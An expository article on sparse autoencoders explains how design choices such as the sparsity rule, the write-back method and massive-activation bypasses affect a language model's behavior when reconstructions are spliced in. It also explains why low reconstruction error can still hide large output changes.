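# How Reconstruction Choices in Sparse Autoencoders Change a Model's Behavior

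## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to put one back into a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one. For each state, it selects a few directions from a large learned set, gives each a weight, and rebuilds the state as their weighted sum. People can often interpret individual directions, which has made SAEs a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. A trained SAE is also called a dictionary, and the directions are its entries.

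The rebuilt state is almost never identical to the original. This matters when a researcher puts the rebuilt state back into the network, either to check that the dictionary has captured what the network uses or to edit one direction and see how the output changes. The later layers then compute on a slightly wrong input, which changes the network's answers. How much they change depends on several decisions about the reconstruction, some of which barely affect the error that SAE training minimizes.

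### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length d. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still popular for experiments, d is 768. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token position, so a text of 100 tokens gives 100 vectors after layer 5 and another 100 after layer 6. Each of these vectors is called an activation, written h.

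A layer does not overwrite the activation. It computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the operation in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = h_old + Attn(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. The activation at any layer is therefore the initial token vector plus everything the layers have added since. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries information from earlier layers to later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

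The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the activation has numbers by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm if only a few concepts are present at a time. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise in other ways.

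If the hypothesis is roughly right, an activation h should be close to a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, and we should be able to learn that set from data. This is an old problem from neuroscience and signal processing called sparse coding. The goal is to find a matrix of directions D and a code z with mostly zero entries such that h ≈ Dz. Conventional methods solve a new optimization problem for every h, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE instead learns an encoder that computes z in one step.

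### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

The whole SAE fits in two lines:

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a function σ that sets most entries of the resulting code to zero. The second line is the decoder, which sums the columns of D, each weighted by its entry in the code, and adds a bias c. Its output ĥ is the reconstruction, and e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. The code is much longer than the activation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 46,080 entries for GPT-2 small, sixty times the length of h. An OpenAI team used 16 million for GPT-4.

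Training adjusts W, b, D and c over billions of activations, or at least hundreds of millions, to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term is the squared error, S(z) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. For a dictionary of a given size, a sparser code normally means a worse reconstruction. The main SAE variants differ in σ and S.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the original recipe. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The penalty pushes small entries to zero, but it also reduces the large ones, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single entry whose correct value is 1. At λ = 1 the SAE minimizes (1 − z)² + z, which gives z =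 1/2, so the reconstruction is half its correct size even though z = 1 would make it perfect. Designers must also fix the length of the columns of D, since an SAE could otherwise make its code arbitrarily small and lengthen the columns to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), their work on GPT-4. Their σ keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so the designer sets the sparsity directly and the main training loss is just the squared error. A small auxiliary term helps prevent dead entries, which have stopped activating.

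**BatchTopK.** A fixed k keeps the same number of entries for every activation, whether it needs many or few. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the n × k largest entries across a batch of n activations, so the number can vary from one activation to another. In their tests, some activations had one active entry and others had more than 80. Outside training, they use a single fixed threshold so that an activation's code doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. They set the threshold by taking the smallest entry kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

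In a **JumpReLU** autoencoder, every entry has its own learned threshold θ. An entry above its threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The penalty S(z) is the number of non-zero entries, so it does not shrink their values. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives no gradient for training the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) solves this by substituting an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold.

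### One forward pass with a dictionary in it

Splicing a dictionary into a network means running the network with the dictionary inserted at some layer, so that later layers receive the dictionary's output. The network's own weights don't change. A toy example with three numbers per activation shows each step.

Let the activation be h = (2, 1, 0.5), and let the dictionary hold four directions of length 1:

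d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), d₂ = (0.8, −0.6, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and all biases are zero. The four results are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.8. A TopK rule with k = 2 keeps the two largest, giving the code z = (2, 1, 0, 0). The decoder computes 2d₁ + d₂ = (2, 1, 0). The error is e = (0, 0, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.25, about 5% of the squared length of h.

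The later layers now receive (2, 1, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0.5). In this toy example, the next token is either "yes" or "no", and the later layers just compute a score for "yes", s = h₁ + 4h₃ − 2, where h₁ and h₃ are the first and third numbers of the activation. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). With the original activation, s is 2 and the probability is 88%. The reconstruction has an error of only 5%, but it lowers s to 0 and the probability to 50%.

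Other sparsity rules give other outputs from the same activation and the same four directions:

| Sparsity rule | Code z | Reconstruction ĥ | Error e | Squared error | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.4 | (2, 1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 88% |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 50% |
| ReLU, code that minimizes the L1 loss at λ = 1 | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1.3, 0.9, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 33% |
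| TopK, k = 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) | 1.25 | 31% |

The L1 code and the TopK code with k = 2 use the same two directions, so shrinkage alone triples the squared error and changes the prediction to "no".

In a real splice, the dictionary usually replaces the activation at every token position at once. Later attention modules mix information across positions, so an error at one token can alter the prediction several tokens later.

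### The standard measurements

Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of non-zero entries in the code over a large sample of activations, written E‖z‖₀. In the toy case with k = 2, L0 is 2. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) advise comparing methods at several levels of L0 between 20 and 200, because many other scores change with L0. Low L0 and low error do not by themselves make a dictionary useful. An SAE with unlimited entries could give every possible activation its own entry and rebuild it perfectly at an L0 of 1, but nobody would learn anything from that dictionary.

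For the quality of the reconstruction, the common number is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error of a dictionary that always outputs the average. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always outputting the average. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) defines FVU as Var(h − ĥ)/Var(h), which gives the same value as long as the errors average to zero.

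FVU involves only the activations. To see the effect on the network one has to run it. The cross-entropy loss of a language model, CE, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The splice cost is the rise in this loss when the reconstruction takes the activation's place:

splice cost = CE(spliced) − CE(original)

Many papers call the splice cost "delta LM loss". If the true next token in the toy case is "yes", the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and the splice cost is 0.57.

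Whether 0.57 is a lot depends on the model and the text, and so researchers often rescale it. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lays out the procedure, one runs the model three times, with the original activations, with the reconstructions, and with the activations set to zero, and computes

loss recovered = (CE(zeroed) − CE(spliced)) / (CE(zeroed) − CE(original))

The original model scores 1 and the model with zeroed activations scores 0. The toy splice scores 0.72. In a real model, zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor dictionary can score well.

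The last measure compares the two output distributions directly. If the original model gives each possible next token the probability p and the spliced model gives it q, then

output KL = Σ p log(p/q)

with the sum running over the vocabulary and the result averaged over positions. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and papers differ in which distribution they write first. In the toy case it is 0.33, whatever the next token turns out to be. The splice cost does depend on it. Had the true token been "no", the original model would have been confidently wrong, and the splice would have *lowered* its loss by 1.43. Output KL registers a change in behavior in both cases, which makes it the closer measure of behavioral faithfulness, the degree to which the spliced model gives the same outputs as the original, mistakes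 included.

### Where the designer chooses

Several details of the toy pass are design choices. For example, it encoded the activation of a single token. A designer can instead average the activations over all positions, encode the average, and copy the reconstruction back to every position.

It also took the dictionary as given. Most dictionaries are trained on squared error, which counts half a unit of error the same in every direction, but the toy network's output is more sensitive to some directions than others. If a different dictionary had rebuilt the activation as (2, 0.5, 0.5), the squared error would again have been 0.25, but the probability would have stayed at 88% because the score for "yes" does not depend on the second number. Braun and colleagues therefore train dictionaries on output KL instead.

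The toy pass discarded the error at write-back, the point where the dictionary's output re-enters the network. This is replacement write-back. The alternative, residual write-back, keeps the error by adding to the original activation only the change that editing the code causes.

A designer also chooses where in the model to splice in an SAE, and can splice in several at once. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It includes SAEs trained at three sites in a layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

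Measurements on real models give reason to doubt that the reconstruction loss always shows which of these choices change the network's output. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU dictionaries at three levels of sparsity. BatchTopK had the lower reconstruction error at all three, but the lower splice cost only at the sparsest, with 16 active entries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active entries. Averaged over the layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of active entries barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the splice cost.

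## Why a low reconstruction error leaves behavior undetermined

A small reconstruction error can accompany a large change in the network's output for two reasons. First, later layers respond much more strongly to errors in some directions than in others, but squared error weights all directions equally. Second, the usual score divides the error by the variance of the activations, and in many models most of that variance lies along a single direction.

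### From an error to a change in the output

The first reason follows from a short calculation. Let u be the vector of vocabulary scores, called logits, at one position. The network's probabilities are pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). Suppose that splicing changes the logits by δ and the probabilities from p to q. Putting both sets of probabilities into the definition of output KL gives

output KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

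If δ is small, the logarithm is about Σ pᵢδᵢ + ½[Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²]. Its first part cancels against the last term of the formula, which leaves

output KL ≈ ½[Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²] = ½ δᵀFδ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The term in brackets is a variance that measures how unevenly the logits shift, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero.

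The next step leads from the activation to the logits. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every number in the activation. Replacing h with ĥ = h − e changes the logits by about −Je when the error is small. The minus sign drops out, and

output KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = JᵀFJ

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write out the same matrix for SAEs and point out that ordinary SAE training minimizes a different distance. They use G only as motivation and do not compute it for a real model.

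The approximation has no first-order term, because output KL is never negative and equals zero when e is zero. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the output KL. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes that the quadratic term is the same for either order of the two distributions. G changes from token to token because J and p do. Since attention spreads an error to later positions, the error's full effect involves a sum of such matrices, one for each position it reaches.

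In the toy network of the previous section, the score for "yes" was h₁ + 4h₃ − 2 and its probability was 88%. For this network, the approximation is ½ × 0.105 × (e₁ + 4e₃)², where 0.105 is 0.88 × 0.12 calculated from the unrounded probabilities. With e₁ = 0 and e₃ = 0.05, it gives 0.0021, and the exact value is 0.0022.

### Errors of equal length

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a squared length of 0.01, so squared error penalizes them equally. But the first error gives an output KL of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, which is a hundred times the second's ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005.

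A useful reference point is an error that points in a random direction. Write it as e = εr, where ε is its length and r is a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions in d dimensions. By symmetry each coordinate of r has an average square of 1/d, and the product of two different coordinates averages to zero. The average of rᵀGr is then tr(G)/d, where tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal entries of G, and so

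expected output KL = ε² tr(G) / 2d

In the two-number example, the expected output KL is 0.01 × 101 / 4, or about 0.25, the average of the two cases. With more dimensions, the worst direction can be much further from the average. Suppose an activation has 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, and G has one sensitive direction with an eigenvalue of 100 and no sensitivity anywhere else. A random error of length 0.1 then gives an expected output KL of 0.00065, while an error of the same length along the sensitive direction still gives 0.5. The reconstruction loss determines ε but not the direction of the error. The next section turns to the experimental question of whether dictionary errors do more harm in practice than random ones.

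Real networks respond more strongly to changes in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early-layer activations toward many different directions and recorded the response downstream. Sensitivity, measured by output KL, varied across directions by a factor of up to about 70. The rotations were large, so this factor gives an idea of the spread but does not estimate the eigenvalues of G.

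Even error and sparsity together do not determine what a reconstruction preserves. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which are simple regressions that predict some variable from the activations. In its two-dimensional example, two reconstructions have the same squared error, 0.25, and the same sparsity, one active entry per activation, but each distorts a readout that the other leaves intact. Deshpande then trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small with an extra loss term for preserving readouts. In three pairs of training runs, these dictionaries distorted readouts 10.6 to 11.4% less than ordinary ones, while the reconstruction error differed by less than a third of a percent.

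A dictionary can improve readouts without improving the model's behavior. Deshpande fits each readout afresh to the reconstructions, whereas the later layers of a network cannot adapt to them because their weights are fixed. The new dictionaries passed a test that their output KL on ordinary text was on average no worse than that of their counterparts, but they did worse on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something in a short story.

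### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumed a small error, but dictionary errors are often large. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log on the Pythia family of open language models, tested dictionaries with eight active entries and found errors that were, on average, about half as long as the activations.

Even in the toy network, the error of 0.5 in the third number produces an exact output KL of 0.33, while the approximation gives 0.21. Reversing the order of the distributions again changes the KL, this time to 0.43.

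Saturation makes the gap much wider. Suppose the original score for "yes" were 10 instead of 2. The network would be almost certain, F would be close to zero, and hardly any error would matter according to G. An error that lowered the score by 12 would have an approximate output KL of 0.003, but the exact value would be 2.1 because the network would now confidently answer "no". Neurons in the later layers saturate in a similar way. A neuron that is switched off contributes nothing to J, but a large enough error can switch it on.

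Transformers show this pattern on a large scale. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that gradually moved an activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed over long stretches, called stable regions, and then changed sharply at the boundaries between them. The boundaries became sharper with training and model size. A matrix G computed well inside a stable region is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of an error that crosses the region's boundary.

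Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the quadratic form more directly. If it holds, an error split evenly between two directions has the same effect as an equally long error in either one, once each direction is rescaled by its own sensitivity. They fitted a more general rule that raises the error's components to a power p, where p = 2 is the quadratic case. Random directions gave an average p of 2.03, SAE decoder directions gave 2.28, and directions that separate matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave 2.42. For the last group, p stayed above 2 in six models, and also when they measured the response by output KL. The departure from the quadratic form is modest, since at p = 2.3 an evenly split error has to be only about 5% longer than a concentrated one to have the same effect.

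G explains why equal errors can have unequal effects, but finding the size of the effect for a particular dictionary requires running the spliced model.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

The second reason concerns the denominator of FVU. In most language models examined so far, a few tokens carry massive activations, meaning that a handful of entries in their vectors are several orders of magnitude larger than usual. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if each attention module and each MLP is counted separately. The fourth block, an MLP, writes the extreme values into the residual stream. Later blocks typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same entries, so the extreme values persist until block 62 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite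 sign. A dictionary trained on a middle layer therefore receives them at full size.

The same tokens are usually attention sinks, meaning that other tokens direct a large share of their attention to them regardless of what the sink tokens mean. The first token of a text is the most common sink. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that punctuation, line breaks and light words such as "the" and "of" can also be sinks. Sun and colleagues explain the link through normalization. Each block first rescales its input to a standard length, and when a few values are far larger than the rest, the rescaled vector is nearly the same for every text. Attention heads can then use it as a fixed target. Sun and colleagues could suppress either the very large values or the sinks by changing the architecture or the training, without making the model worse at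 predicting text. However, a model that has already learned to use sinks depends on them.

Activations vary most along their first principal component (PC1), or the main direction for short. Let v be a unit vector in this direction and let w₁ be the fraction of total variance along it. A few enormous activation vectors pointing the same way can push w₁ close to 1.

Split the error e into the part along v and the part at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of e. The variance splits in the same way, into w₁ times the total along v and (1 − w₁) times the total elsewhere. Dividing each part of the error by its own share of the variance gives one FVU for the main direction and one for the rest, and

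FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

If the dictionary rebuilds the main direction almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and FVU_content is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported FVU. At w₁ = 0.99, a dictionary that loses 30% of the variance outside the main direction has a reported FVU of only 0.003.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in ten language models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama 3.1 70B. They took activations from the middle of each model over 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK dictionaries on these activations, usually five per model from different random starting points. Each dictionary had 64 active entries and four times as many total entries as the activation has dimensions. The main direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9%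 of the variance.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Its dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance but lost 33% of the variance outside the main direction, so the reported score understated that error by a factor of about 890. Calling what lies outside the main direction "content" seems fair, because Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on Qwen's activations for four text-classification tasks and got an average accuracy of 86% with or without the main direction, but only 39% from the main direction alone.

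The Pythia log contains a milder example of the same distortion. With eight active entries, explained variance in a middle layer rose from 81% in the 70-million-parameter model to 96% in the 410-million-parameter one. It rose even though the squared error per token grew almost fourfold, because the variance grew eighteenfold. Splicing raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 77%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the dictionaries had seen only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens and 32 active entries, the smaller model's loss rose more. The log is therefore good evidence that the explained-variance score is inflated, but it only weakly suggests that splicing raises loss more in larger models.

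### Removing the main direction and adding it back

Delisle and Tan propose a repair, which they call a bypass:

1. Compute the average activation h̄ and the main direction v from the training activations.
2. Subtract from each activation the average and its component along v, which is (vᵀ(h − h̄))v.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. When splicing, add the average and the exact component along v to the output of the SAE.

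With D, z and c for the decoder, the code and the decoder bias as before, the reconstruction is

ĥ = h̄ + c + Dz + (vᵀ(h − h̄))v

The fourth step is essential. The network cannot run properly without the main direction, v, although v has little to do with the meaning of the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced the component along v with its average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Removing a random direction instead changed each loss by less than 0.01.

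The table shows their results for the nine models on which they measured splice cost. An arrow points from the standard dictionary's result to the result for the dictionary with the bypass.

| Model | w₁ | FVU, standard | Content FVU | Splice cost | Fall in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 | 8.3% |
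| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 → 0.278 | 0.238 → 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 → 0.147 | 0.159 → 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.176 → 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 | 4.7% |
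| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 | 2.8% |

Standard FVU is a poor guide to splice cost. Gemma 2 9B's FVU is 180 times Qwen's, but its splice cost is 30% lower. Content FVU removes most of this distortion but still misranks the models. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. These rankings are only rough, because models with different baseline losses are hard to compare.

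Comparisons within one model are cleaner. In a separate experiment, Delisle and Tan whitened the activations before training, rescaling them to make the variance more nearly equal in all directions. On Qwen, this multiplied total FVU by 2.4, but content FVU fell by 39% and the loss of the spliced model fell from 2.505 to 2.465. A user who relied on total FVU, the standard score, would have picked the worse dictionary. On GPT-2, whitening lowered content FVU slightly, from 0.137 to 0.134, but the spliced loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136. Content FVU corrects for the dominant direction but still weights all the other directions equally, regardless of G.

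The bypass improves the rest of the reconstruction mostly by freeing active entries. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, a standard dictionary uses about 63 of its 64 active entries on directions that partly overlap with v, which leaves about one for everything else. In Qwen, it uses 27 entries this way even on ordinary tokens, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B, which is probably why Qwen gains so much more. The comparison slightly favors the bypass, because it carries the component along v as a 65th number. When the bypass was limited to 63 active entries, for a total of 64 numbers, it kept 99% of the improvement in content FVU on Qwen and between 68% and 80% on three other models.

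The bypass also changes the effect of editing the code. A TopK dictionary need not represent the main direction with a single entry. For example, it could use two entries, ½v + 0.87w and ½v − 0.87w, where w is a unit vector at right angles to v. Their sum is v because the parts along w cancel, so giving both entries the weight a reconstructs the activation a·v perfectly. Setting one of the weights to zero breaks the cancellation and leaves a squared error of 0.75a² outside the main direction, which is enormous when a is large. The entry then appears to be very important to the model, although another training run would have produced a different pair. Of the 50 entries whose removal raised Qwen's loss most, only 6% had a close match in a dictionary trained from another starting point, compared with 99.5% when the bypass was used.

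### Where the repair helps little

The two Gemma models have the smallest w₁ in the table, and their standard dictionaries already give consistent results across runs. Content FVU falls by about 1% in both, and the splice cost by less than 5%. The GPT-2 figures also need some caution, since each splice cost in the table comes from a single pair of dictionaries. In the comparison that included whitening, which averaged three training runs on fewer passages, the bypass left GPT-2's spliced loss unchanged at 4.114 but lowered Qwen's from 2.505 to 2.462.

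For some models, a simpler step is enough: leaving out the first token of each passage. This lowers w₁ from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen, w₁ stays at 99.7% because other tokens also carry massive activations.

Many public dictionaries avoid most of the problem through preprocessing. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, which brings the massive ones down to the size of the rest. For one of these dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the content FVU was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations, but 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. The typical ratio was also close to 1 in Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, although it reached 1.56 in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, the typical ratio was 2.1. A ratio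 near 1 means that the total FVU doesn't noticeably understate the content error, but that error can still be large. The Llama Scope dictionaries lost between 32% and 44% of the variance by either measure.

Qwen Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, instead leaves extremely long activations out of its training data. These activations occur at about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers. When those tokens are excluded, the dictionaries' total and content FVU nearly agree. On all tokens, one early-layer dictionary had a total FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always giving the average activation. These errors matter for splicing because the attention heads depend on the extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 dictionaries on filtered activations and spliced them in at every token, which gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard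 dictionaries. Anyone who splices in a dictionary trained this way should keep the original activations at the extreme tokens.

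## Whether dictionary errors do more harm than random errors of the same size

In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that dictionary errors in the residual stream of GPT-2 small did at least twice as much damage as random errors of the same length. If dictionary errors pointed in random directions, splicing would do about as much damage as adding random noise of that length. Later work traced much of the gap to the kind of noise used in the comparison. The size of the remaining gap varies between layers, and nobody has explained why.

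### The original comparison

Gurnee inserted public dictionaries for GPT-2 small's residual stream into the model, one layer at a time, and ran it on 2 million tokens of text. In one run, the reconstruction ĥ replaced each activation h. In the other, the replacement was h + εr, where ε is the length of the dictionary's error on that token and r is a random unit vector. Both replacements therefore have the same squared error.

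The reconstruction's output KL averaged 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random replacement, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was two to four times as large. For small errors, output KL grows with the square of the error's length, so a random error would have to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long to produce the same output KL.

The damage must come from the change in the activation's direction rather than from shrinkage, which makes reconstructions shorter than the original activations. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the output, and stretching the reconstruction back to the original length slightly increased its output KL.

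Errors might also add up across token positions. If a dictionary makes similar errors on n neighboring tokens, an attention head that averages them gets an error about as large as each one. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their average is smaller by a factor of about √n. To test this, Gurnee replaced only the activation at position 32 in 16,000 passages and measured the outputs at that position and later ones. Both kinds of error did less damage than before, but the output KL from dictionary errors was still more than twice that from random errors at position 32, and also at position 33 except when the splice was in layer 11.

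The gap between dictionary errors and random errors varies a great deal from token to token. For a handful of tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random replacements at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random replacement, and others did far more. The whole distribution of output KL was higher for the dictionary, so a few outliers don't explain the higher average. Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in other layers too, but Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens had large gaps, and the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

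For dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in length explained more of it. The smaller effect makes sense because a residual-stream dictionary replaces the sum of everything the network has computed so far, whereas an attention dictionary replaces a single layer's contribution. A reader who repeated part of the experiment on the attention output of GPT-2's first layer reported a very large output KL for random perturbations, but matched the perturbations to the dictionary by angle instead of by distance, so the two results are hard to compare.

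### Noise that resembles real activations

Gurnee suspected from the start that random noise might do too little harm to be a fair comparison. Suppose that an activation has 1,000 dimensions, that real activations vary in only 500 of them, and that later layers hardly respond to the other 500. About half of the random noise's squared length then lies in dimensions where it does little harm, while an error made up of real activation content lies entirely in the dimensions that affect later layers.

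The quadratic approximation from the previous section turns this into a formula. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Noise with the same pattern of variation and an average squared length of ε² has the covariance matrix ε²C/tr(C), and so

expected output KL = ε² tr(GC) / (2 tr(C))

For isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, the expected value was ε² tr(G)/2d. Dividing one by the other gives

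ratio = d · tr(GC) / (tr(G) · tr(C))

If the 500 dimensions that matter are all equally variable and equally sensitive, the ratio is 1000 × 500 / (500 × 500) = 2. That is close to the lower end of Gurnee's range, without anything unusual in the dictionary. The ratio can also be below 1. In the earlier two-number example, where G had the entries 100 and 1, activations with a variance of 9 along the sensitive direction and 1 along the other give a ratio of 1.8. Swapping the two variances gives 0.2. Whether covariance explains the gap therefore depends on the directions in which a real model's activations vary.

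Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran Gurnee's test with more realistic noise. An earlier experiment had pushed an activation h toward some other activation x. The direction of such a push is x − h, which partly erases the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this alone makes the push more damaging. They instead used the difference x₁ − x₂ between two activations unrelated to h, in two versions:

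- In the covariance-matched version, x₁ and x₂ are random draws from a normal distribution fitted to real activations.
- In the real mixture, x₁ and x₂ are activations that the model produced on other text.

Isotropic noise reproduced the large gap that Gurnee found. With either of the new kinds of noise, the random error's output KL was generally much closer to the dictionary error's. The best match was at layer 6, halfway through the network, where dictionaries at many levels of sparsity did almost exactly as much damage as covariance-matched noise. The two new kinds of noise also had similar effects at that layer. Apparently, the covariance accounts for most of why real differences between activations do more damage than isotropic noise.

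Lee and Heimersheim found that the match was less consistent in other layers, varying considerably for reasons they do not explain. Their result therefore removes the anomaly at layer 6 but only reduces it across the network. They also caution that an average over 2 million tokens may hide differences in how individual outputs respond.

They then stretched the dictionary's errors at layer 6 to lengths of up to 101, beyond the average distance of 82 between two real activations. For dictionaries trained on squared error, output KL rose with length much as it did for covariance-matched noise. At equal length, however, the errors of sparser dictionaries did more damage. Greater sparsity therefore makes the errors longer and also turns them in more harmful directions.

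Dictionaries trained on output KL, like those of Braun and colleagues, gave a different curve, in which the damage stayed low up to an error length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Their errors are large by the usual measure but mostly point in directions that do little damage. This is the clearest evidence that the training objective influences the direction of the error as well as its length.

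### Errors along the network's own features

A reader of Gurnee's post proposed instead that dictionary errors are harmful because dictionaries have learned the right directions. Under superposition, each feature interferes slightly with the others, and later layers need some way to suppress this interference. A random error is almost perpendicular to every feature, so it changes each of them by a tiny amount that the network can filter out. An error in the weight of a dictionary entry changes one feature by a lot, so it passes through the filter.

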